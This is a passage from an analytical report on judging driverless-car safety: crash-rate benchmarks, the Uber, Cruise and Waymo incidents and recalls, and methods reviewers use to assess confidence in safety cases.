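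Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared automated cars in San Francisco with Uber and other ride-hail drivers, who work in similar places at similar times. Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles there, too few to conclude much about injuries. Waymo says there are still no public crash and mileage data for making this comparison across many kinds of outcome.

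The method of calculating the benchmark can matter as much as the choice of drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the Institute's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and much of the rest probably comes from Waymo's focus on the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's own injury rate across all cities is 0.67, which is 55% lower than the Institute's human rate of 1.49, even though Waymo's rate includes very minor injuries and the human rate is not corrected for unreported crashes.

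#### New cities

A good record in Phoenix is little evidence of safety in snow, and none of Waymo's reported cities gets much of it. In the conditions where Waymo has driven, its results have held up fairly well. In Austin, where the Institute had data on only two crashes, Waymo has now driven 21 million miles with 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. In Atlanta, it has driven 8.6 million miles with 87% fewer. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher and co-author of the checklist, told Waymo that the consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions.

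These percentages are a poor guide to how well the cars drive in each place. Waymo's reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, but its injury rates there are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Most of the difference comes from the human benchmarks, which are 6.71 and 2.49 respectively. A company preparing to enter city C should therefore predict its crash rate there and compare it with the rate for local drivers, rather than assume another 82% reduction.

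### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

The Institute's sample includes 53 crashes of cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Ten were at least possibly reportable to the police, and none of those ten counted as driverless. The count of ten can't be interpreted without the cars' mileage. Ten crashes would be about two and a half times the human rate over one million miles, and about a quarter of it over ten million.

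Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the Institute's study period. Like the others, it has to report its crashes under the federal order but not its mileage. Tesla's much larger record with driver assistance can't substitute for robotaxi data, because a person has to supervise that system and can step in before a crash.

Jang's method compares the *kinds* of crashes, so it needs no mileage data and can include every company that files federal reports. Two differences from human drivers held up under all the definitions Jang tried. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes (0.23 to 0.46 times the human share), and so did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). But 79% of the driverless crashes were Waymo's and nearly all the rest were Cruise's, so the result supports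 very few conclusions about Tesla or Zoox. The mix of crashes also can't show how often they happen, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix.

The federal order doesn't apply in China, where Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis. Assessing their safety would require complete crash reports, driverless mileage by city, and a human benchmark from the same streets. Police reporting, traffic and the share of people on scooters differ from those in American cities, so neither Waymo's crash rate nor its human benchmarks can substitute for local data. Even if a company published a total of driverless miles without a serious crash, an outsider would need to check which incidents it counted.

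## What failures and incidents reveal about the evidence

An investigation of one incident can explain why a company's evidence missed a danger, although it can't produce a crash rate. Investigators can demand software logs, internal messages and staffing records that outsiders rarely see.

### Uber, 2018

At the end of 2017, Uber said that its test cars had driven two million miles in self-driving mode, always with an operator at the wheel. The absence of deaths over that distance was weak evidence of safety. At the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's study, a fleet would have a 98% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet ten times as dangerous would still have an 80% chance. Uber's crash record looked reassuring. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, later counted 37 crashes in self-driving mode over 18 months.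 In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and hard braking would have stopped the car in about three seconds. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for another second because engineers had added a delay to prevent braking for false alarms.

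Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking during self-driving and relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the operator was looking at a phone.

Uber's safety argument depended on an attentive operator, and the company had little evidence that its operators were paying attention. In autumn 2017, it had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. A camera faced the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings, and the company had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause of the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and weak safety culture among the contributing factors.

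The two million miles couldn't have revealed much of this because they reflected the software and its operators together, and some came from cars with two operators. Process evidence, such as a monthly review of the camera recordings, could have exposed the problem before anyone died.

Uber stopped road testing for nine months. When it resumed, each car had two operators, the Volvo's built-in emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's software no longer delayed emergency braking. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads.

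### Cruise, 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reported in 2023 that its cars had less than half as many collisions per mile over their first million driverless miles as human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

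Cruise staff met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the staff had meant to play the full video without describing what it showed. Connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and the staff didn't point out the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and in November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

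Two parts of the evidence had failed. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, but the safety case needed evidence that the car could tell when someone was underneath it. The case also relied on Cruise to describe its own crashes fully. Cruise did report this one, so a crash count would have been correct but left out the worst of what happened.

Doubt about whether a company reports honestly can greatly weaken the evidence from a good safety record. Suppose a safe fleet always produces a good record, while an unsafe fleet does so 5% of the time if the company reports honestly. A good record then raises an assessor's confidence that the fleet is safe from 50% to about 95%. If there is an even chance that the company leaves out whatever looks bad, so that even an unsafe fleet's record looks good, the same record raises confidence only to about 66%. More driving adds little confidence,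 because even an endless good record would leave the assessor at about 67%.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information and that its cars weren't safe for the public. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. In 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept extra reporting requirements. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

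### Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026

Waymo had much more evidence than either company when its trouble with school buses began. Its cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, with a good injury record. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm retracts.

Waymo described the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to stop the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and the feature had caused no known problems. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on.

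The first known case came on 22 September, about a week after Waymo deployed the release widely. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a bus while children were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the news and opened an investigation in October.

The first evidence to fail was the evidence used to carry confidence over from the previous release. The update changed the car's behaviour around school buses through a feature the engineers hadn't modified, and the release review didn't catch the change.

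Waymo's engineers wrote a software fix to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. The recall covered 3,067 cars, and after "successful validation" of the fix, every affected car had it by 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

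More cars passed school buses after that. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

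The November fix stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the bus's way. In January, the car got a wrong answer from a member of the remote staff. A test of the fix could have succeeded completely without checking the remote staff's answers. The company had evidence that it had removed one cause, but to show that the children were safe, it needed evidence that the cars would stay stopped.

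#### How to tell whether the fix worked

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether Waymo's fix for school bus safety violations was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

Even if most of the incidents came after the fix, the fix may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards may be much longer. If there were 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly number would have fallen by 70%. The later incidents do show that the fix didn't solve the whole problem.

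Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has received no citations for passing school buses since March. Waymo's recall filing lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about 1.6 a week. At that rate, two weeks without a citation would suggest some improvement. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by 90%, Waymo would need about 18 school weeks without one. By early November 2026 it had roughly 20, excluding the summer holidays.

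Taken at face value, Waymo's statement is fairly good evidence of a large drop in citations. But fewer citations mean fewer violations only if school districts kept looking for them as hard as before. Citations also miss some incidents, including the first known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring. And the clean period began months after the November fix, so it is evidence for whatever changes Waymo made later rather than for that fix.

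#### Where the investigations stand

NHTSA's query, which replaced the October 2025 investigation, was still open in early December 2026. It can lead to a demand for another recall, but it isn't a finding that the fix failed. The NTSB was still investigating the Austin incidents in November. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. NHTSA has a separate investigation, opened after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026.

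### Waymo on freeways, 2026

Waymo's overall injury record remained good throughout 2026, but its cars kept driving into freeway construction zones. They did so six times in Phoenix in April, passing ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

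Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The update was meant to help the car recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that entered one.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were running a "traffic break", in which police hold back all lanes at once. The car went onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it. Waymo updated its software that day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones,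 according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that before lifting the ban, the state wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A better average crash rate wouldn't provide that proof.

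#### Why the injury record didn't show the hazard

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November. By the classical bound, 11 entries without a collision are consistent with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry. That limit is too low, because the bound assumes independent trials, and three cars entering the same closure on the same night aren't independent.

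A serious hazard of this kind would barely change crash totals. If each entry had a 10% chance of injuring someone, the 11 entries would cause about one injury crash in under six weeks. Waymo's whole fleet would have about 15 over the same period at its long-run rate. The total would rise by around 7%, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation, though the extra risk would fall largely on a small group of people working beside the road.

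Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while California called them recurring. Eleven incidents are few compared with the millions of miles the fleet drove, but the better comparison is with the number of closures the cars encountered, which Waymo hasn't published. The cars entered about one in 1,800 closures if they encountered 20,000, but about one in 18 if they encountered only 200.

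In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls such patterns "risk hot spots", meaning incidents that share an identifiable feature. They worry him most when they concentrate risk on vulnerable people. He imagines a country where self-driving cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit in a school-zone crosswalk by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would call those cars acceptably safe, so Koopman treats fewer deaths overall as one requirement among several.

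A reader objected to Koopman that if robotaxis are much safer overall but worse in some rare cases, the trade may be worth making. Koopman answered that society will in practice judge them incident by incident, even if that isn't the best way to minimise total harm. This is a prediction about public opinion and doesn't settle whether the trade is right. But the choice is often less stark than the reader suggests. Waymo could keep its cars off freeways while it worked on the problem and still operate them on city streets, where most of its safety record comes from.

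### What recalls and case reports can support

A recall is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect, with a plan to remedy it. Because Waymo owns its cars, it can update all of them remotely, sometimes before it files the notice. Its recent recalls used different kinds of remedy:

| Filed | What the cars did | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | Software update, already complete |
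| May 2026 | Slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Tighter weather limits and new maps, with a final fix in development |
| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update and changes to operations, already complete |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips, with a final fix in development |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update, already complete |

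A recall is good evidence that a defect existed, since the company has little reason to invent one, but much weaker evidence that the defect has been fixed. The filings for school buses and construction zones both described a completed software remedy, and both kinds of incident happened again. A restriction on where cars drive is easier to verify than a software remedy, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. An assessor reviewing a software remedy in a safety case should ask what the company tested, whether the tests covered other causes of the same behaviour, and how many relevant encounters the cars have had since the remedy.

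The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety. A company that monitors its fleet closely will find more defects than one that doesn't. Koopman also points out that recalls address specific defects, so a car can crash more often than others and never be recalled if nobody can identify why.

Case reports are similarly limited, because they can't give a failure rate unless someone also counts the encounters that went well. But a single case can disprove a claim that the car *always* stays stopped for a school bus, and it can show where an argument has a gap. The January case in Austin showed that the argument needed a claim about the accuracy of remote staff, with its own evidence.

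The number of reported failures varies by source. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars, NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the district, and Waymo's filing lists 12 citations related to the fault it fixed. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations, but the two cities' counts alone can't show where Waymo's cars are safer, because the cities may differ in their numbers of Waymo cars, school buses, and buses with cameras.

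In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for the exact software version in each incident, which would distinguish failures of the software fix from failures in cars that had not yet received it. Neither set of data is public, and NHTSA has also kept the total number of incidents confidential.

### Whether a fleet ten times larger has new problems

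In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman argues that each tenfold increase in fleet size turns more rare quirks into regular problems. With ten cars, a company can be content if they drive down the road without hitting anything. With 100, it has to deal with blocked streets, wet concrete and passengers getting out in dangerous places. With 1,000, the cars often meet unfamiliar situations that people can manage to get through. He cites a grass fire in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and move it.

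The multiplication behind this argument is easy to check. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that Waymo had about 2,000 cars and drove about two million miles a week, or roughly 52,000 miles per car per year. The table gives the expected number of events per year at that mileage:

| Average distance between events | 100 cars | 1,000 cars | 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 5.2 | 52 | 520 |
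| 10 million miles | 0.52 | 5.2 | 52 |
| 100 million miles | 0.05 | 0.52 | 5.2 |
| 1 billion miles | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

An event that happens once per 100 million miles would occur about once every 19 years in a fleet of 100 cars. With 1,000 cars it would occur about once every two years, and with 10,000 about five times a year. To keep the number of events per year steady as the fleet grows tenfold, the company has to cut the rate per mile by 90%.

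Waymo's school-bus fault led to twelve citations in about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is one citation per 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had staged the August release, starting with 100 cars for two weeks, those cars would have driven about 200,000 miles, with only a 15% chance of a citation.

The table supports only part of Koopman's argument. It shows that known kinds of trouble become more frequent, but he also expects *new* kinds to become visible. Whether they do depends on how many rare hazards exist, which nobody knows in advance. Waymo's history fits his prediction. Its recalls covered 1,212 cars in May 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, and between those dates it reported trouble with school buses, floods, construction zones and police hand signals. But Waymo also added cities and freeways in that time, so fleet size alone can't explain these problems.

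The total number of incidents can rise without each mile becoming more dangerous. One reader of Koopman's essay objected that it counts every robotaxi mistake while treating the human drivers they replace as neutral. Human drivers also block streets and pass school buses, as five apparently did in Austin. If robotaxis replace human driving, the fair comparison is between the robotaxi rate and the human rate for each kind of problem.

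That comparison leaves out the fact that cars in a fleet can all make the same mistake. The seven cars that entered the Bay Area construction lanes on the night of 18 May all made the same error. With ten times as many cars in the area, far more could have followed before staff noticed. A company with 10,000 cars therefore needs evidence about how quickly it can detect the first such error and keep the other cars away.

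## How reviewers judge a safety case

A company with 10,000 cars can collect alarms, logs and staffing records to show how quickly it would catch an error shared across its fleet. A reviewer then has to read that material with the rest of the safety case and decide whether it is good enough. Aurora's safety case for driving without an operator has almost 500 claims, so the reviewer has to combine judgments about many parts into a judgment of the whole.

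### What practitioners do

In 2024, researchers published interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in an assurance case. The most common methods were review by colleagues, a deliberate search for defeaters, and comparison with checklists. Participants preferred to express their judgments in words and had concerns about numerical methods. They said they were discouraged from using formal methods of any kind by the extra work, poor guidance, subjective results that were hard to interpret, and doubt about whether the methods could be trusted.

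Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common each practice is across the industry, but the complaints are specific enough to act on. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) uses practitioners' needs as requirements for a new method, Certus. A reviewer rates their belief in the evidence with phrases such as "very high" and sets rules for how it affects belief in the claims the evidence supports. These rules can depend on live data, so belief that remote staff answer correctly, for example, could fall from "very high" to "low" as soon as their weekly error rate passes a limit. This suits a system that changes with every release, although Diemert's analyses and single case study can't show whether reviewers who use Certus make better decisions.

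*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how a safety case of several hundred pages can lead to superficial review rounds, in which reviewers check the presentation more than the argument. The people writing the case may also assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do, and leave out information an outsider would need.

### Whether reviewers find the same flaws

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers separately read three real safety cases and mark faulty reasoning. In the safety case for a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, one reviewer marked 15 fallacies and the other marked 18, but only four were the same.

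The four fallacies that both reviewers found were all uses of evidence that doesn't bear on the claim. Nearly all fallacies of this kind came from a single inference that the case repeats, and one reviewer stopped marking it after the first few times. Between them, the reviewers found 13 fallacies of other kinds, but none in common. For example, each marked two passages as ambiguous, but they chose different ones.

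The two reviewers agreed more on a proposal for a unified European air traffic system, where one marked ten fallacies and the other eight, with four in common. Both noticed that the argument covered each area separately and left out handovers of aircraft between controllers. A driverless-car company could make the same mistake by arguing that its software is safe and its remote staff are competent, without examining the questions that pass between them. In the third case, about storing radioactive waste, one reviewer marked three fallacies and the other marked none, though they later agreed that one of the three was sound reasoning.

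The two reviewers judged the reasoning, not the safety of the systems, and neither was an expert in aviation or nuclear waste. Nobody knows how many fallacies they both missed, but the overlap between their findings allows a rough estimate, using the method biologists use to estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. In the air traffic proposal, one reviewer found 10 fallacies and the other found 8, with 4 in common, which gives an estimate of 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 fallacies. Together they found 14. The estimate assumes that every fallacy is equally easy to spot. If some are hard for everyone to spot, the true number is higher.

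Individual reviewers aren't very consistent either. In an experiment by Cyra and Górski, 31 master's students rated the strength of argument steps on a five-point scale. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reports that when a student rated the same step twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of step.

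A company could measure how well its reviewers find flaws by planting some in a copy of its safety case, such as a test record from the wrong release. If the reviewers find six of 20 planted flaws, they have about a 70% chance of missing a similar real one. If they then reported no flaws in the real safety case, that would be weak evidence that it is sound.

### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose R's pedestrian detector has passed a test, and a reviewer wants to know how confident to be that it is adequate in fog. The reviewer can use a Bayesian network, in which each node represents something uncertain and arrows show which nodes affect which. The reviewer supplies the probability of each outcome given the nodes that lead to it. Here the nodes are whether the detector is adequate, whether the labels on the test images are sound, and whether the detector passes the test.

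Say the reviewer starts with 50% confidence in the detector and 90% in the labels. With sound labels, an adequate detector would pass 95% of the time and an inadequate one 10%. With bad labels, either would pass 80% of the time. Then

P(pass | adequate) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.935

P(pass | inadequate) = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.170

Confidence after a pass is 0.935 / (0.935 + 0.170), or about 85%. It would be 90% if the labels were certainly sound.

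The network becomes more useful when there is a second test. Passing that test raises confidence to about 97% if different people labelled its images, but only to about 92% if both tests depend on the same labels, because bad labels could explain both passes.

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Dempster–Shafer theory separates these situations by letting reviewers leave part of their belief uncommitted. For example, a reviewer might assign 0.7 to the claim being true and 0.1 to it being false, and leave 0.2 uncommitted. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, calls these three shares belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After five successful tests and no failures, its usual formula gives a belief of 5/7 and an uncertainty of 2/7. CUBICS calculates the uncertainty for each driving situation in the same way.

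Dempster's rule combines two pieces of evidence by multiplying their shares, discarding the combinations in which they contradict each other, and rescaling the rest to add up to one. If a second piece assigns 0.6 to the claim being true and leaves 0.4 open, the combined shares are about 0.87 for, 0.04 against and 0.09 open. The result doesn't show how much contradiction was discarded, so a reviewer should check that amount separately.

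### From parts to the whole

Reviewers then use their confidence in the evidence to judge how confident to be in the main claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried two simple rules for this on part of a safety case for an advanced AI model: multiplying the confidence in each part, and adding up the doubts. With just seven parts, both rules required 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% for the whole.

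Requiring every claim to be true is unworkable in a large safety case. With 500 independent claims, 99.9% confidence in each gives only about 61% confidence that all are true. To reach 95%, a reviewer would need about 99.99% confidence in each, and nobody can tell 99.9% from 99.99% by judgment.

Both rules come from earlier work by Bloomfield and Rushby. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend them for general use, because they produce very low confidence in the top claim almost regardless of what the argument is. Their new method chooses a rule according to how the supporting claims relate to one another. The table applies it to two supporting claims, with 90% confidence in one and 80% in the other:

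| How the two claims support the main one | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Both have to hold, and they may be related | Add the doubts | 70% |
| Both have to hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 72% |
| Each covers half of the risk | Take the weighted average | 85% |
| One covers everything the other does | Take the higher | 90% |
| Each checks the whole claim in an independent way | Multiply the doubts | 98% |

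The inputs are the same in every row, but the answers range from 70% to 98%. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on how the claims fit together than on whether the first figure should be 90% or 88%.

The method also multiplies the result by confidence in the side condition, which can make the final figure too low. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if the two methods are independent. The assessor is 90% confident that they are diverse and independent enough, so the method multiplies 99.5% by 0.9 and gets 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the analysis also supports the claim. The test result still applies if the methods overlap, so a more sensible estimate gives 99.5% a weight of 0.9 and 95% a weight of 0.1, which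 produces about 99%.

### When the numbers mislead

Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 techniques for calculating confidence in an assurance case. Most used Bayesian networks, Dempster–Shafer theory or a related method. The techniques were usually supported by a worked example with a plausible answer. When Graydon and Holloway made small changes to the published examples, nine of the 12 techniques gave implausible answers. Two of the other three had no worked example to change, and the third's example wasn't suitable.

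In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers have eliminated one of them is very poor. The calculated support for the claim that all the hazards are under control falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighs the poor evidence. If the analyst then describes 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, the support drops to 0.08. The technique now rejects a case that it accepted before, even though the system and the evidence are the same.

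Another technique calculated confidence in a system's safety partly from confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut the latter from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. A third technique rated a hazard log as highly trustworthy if someone other than its author had checked it and there were records of both people's training and competence. A log could earn this rating even if those records showed that both people were incompetent.

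Few of the 12 techniques specified how much confidence would justify putting a system into service. Graydon and Holloway want evidence that different people get similar results with a technique, that harmless differences in how they write the argument don't change the result, and that systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Agreement alone isn't enough, since a technique that always reported "medium" would give everyone the same result. Barrett and colleagues propose replacing a panel of human experts with language models, partly because the models' estimates would be reproducible, but reproducibility alone isn't enough here either.

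Bloomfield and Rushby report that their new method isn't vulnerable to these counterexamples. For hazards, it weights each supporting claim by its share of the risk, so combining 19 hazards into one adds their weights and leaves the total unchanged. But the average can still hide a failure. With 80% confidence in 20 of 21 equal hazards and 5% in the other, the average is still 76%. Reviewers are protected from this because they have to resolve the failed hazard before they calculate anything, but a regulator who sees only the final number isn't.

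Words for likelihood can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the rubber seals in cold weather. Numbers are most useful during a review for finding which doubts would change the conclusion, and least useful as a pass mark.

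### Assurance 2.0

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound, then try to defeat it, and only then do a calculation, if they do one at all.

Suppose the company claims that R fails in fewer than one in 1,000 foggy-morning encounters, and cites as evidence 3,000 simulated encounters without a failure. A reviewer then discovers that all 3,000 were variations on two real mornings. This discovery is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the connection between the evidence and the claim without showing that the claim is false. A log of R failing repeatedly in real fog would be a rebutting defeater, because it would be evidence against the claim itself.

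The company can answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument. It has to examine any remaining doubt and decide openly that the risk is negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a belief justified when a thorough search for defeaters leaves no credible doubt that would change the conclusion. They also suggest writing a "countercase", a full argument that the system is unsafe. Someone writing a countercase for R would start from the cyclists at dusk and the missing foggy mornings, and see how strong an argument they could make.

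No reviewer can prove that a search for defeaters was complete, and published examples help only a little. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts known defeaters into seven categories. The researchers searched two decades of papers and ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, some of them their own work on small drones. They often found partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters.

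#### What a test result means

Assurance 2.0 also separates what someone measured from what the measurement is supposed to show. The measured claim is that R passed 3,000 simulated encounters, and the useful claim is that R will fail in fewer than one in 1,000 real ones. A reviewer can accept the measured claim by checking the test records, but the useful claim needs a separate argument.

For a statistical test, part of that argument is the classical bound, under which 3,000 clean encounters are just enough to support this claim. The encounters have to represent real driving, and the results have to be independent. The company also has to show that R was the software tested and that the check on each result would have detected a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby would write these conditions down as a general theory of sound testing, have it reviewed separately, and reuse it. The next release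 would then need new results and new evidence that the conditions held, but the company wouldn't have to develop the argument again.

This arrangement also separates two kinds of uncertainty. The failure rate of one in 1,000 is part of the claim about R, while the reviewer's doubt about whether the check on each result worked applies to the claim itself. Simulating more encounters wouldn't reduce that doubt.

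### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away the rest. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could be dangerous.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe, because the type had been flying for about 30 years. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

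Supporters of safety cases acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without such bias. Bloomfield and Rushby propose making the search for defeaters part of the case, so that finding a flaw counts as progress. They also warn against overcorrecting, since anxious authors may add unnecessary evidence "just in case" and nervous reviewers may reject good systems.

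Another reply is that the alternatives have failed too. According to Graydon and Holloway, a British committee found in the 1970s that fixed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain adopted safety cases partly to make operators examine their own risks. The Nimrod case suggests that requiring a safety case isn't enough to solve the problem, because people can write one without thinking too.

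Neither side can show whether systems with safety cases have fewer accidents than similar systems under other rules, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. Leveson's objection is still a good reason to want a reviewer whose job is to find fault. Bias can be hard to see in the finished document. Greenwell and colleagues left wishful thinking out of their list of fallacies because people are unlikely to write it explicitly into a safety argument. It is more likely to lead them to skip a test or omit a result.

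### Insiders, paid auditors and regulators

Internal reviewers, like those at Waymo, have the best access to records but also the most reason to want a launch. An outside auditor depends less on the result but usually sees only what the client agrees to show. A regulator can demand documents by law but often has fewer specialists and may get involved only after something has gone wrong.

Adding reviewers helps only so much if they all read the same file, because none of them can see what the company left out. Suppose one reviewer finds 60% of the serious flaws visible in the file, and another, working independently, finds 50%. Together they miss 20% of the visible flaws. If a fifth of all serious flaws concern things the company left out, they miss 36% of the total. A third independent reviewer as good as the second would reduce that to 28%. No number of further reviewers could bring it below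 20% by reading the file alone, but access to the test logs could.

Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, had approved the work without checking it properly. A reader therefore needs to know what an auditor examined, as well as whose name is on the report.

Outside reviews of driverless-car companies vary widely in scope. The audit Waymo cites for its remote help programme compared the programme with industry practice. It covered one part of the service, so it doesn't support claims about how the software drives. Following industry practice also doesn't establish how often remote staff give the right answer, which was the weak point in the Austin school-bus case.

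Edge Case reviewed Aurora's safety case in 2026. A review of this kind can find missing claims and weak arguments. It can't confirm that the trucks behave as the test reports describe unless the reviewers also trace results back to the original data or repeat some of the tests. Torc's outside check is narrower because it concerns whether the case is complete, and a complete case can still rest on poor evidence.

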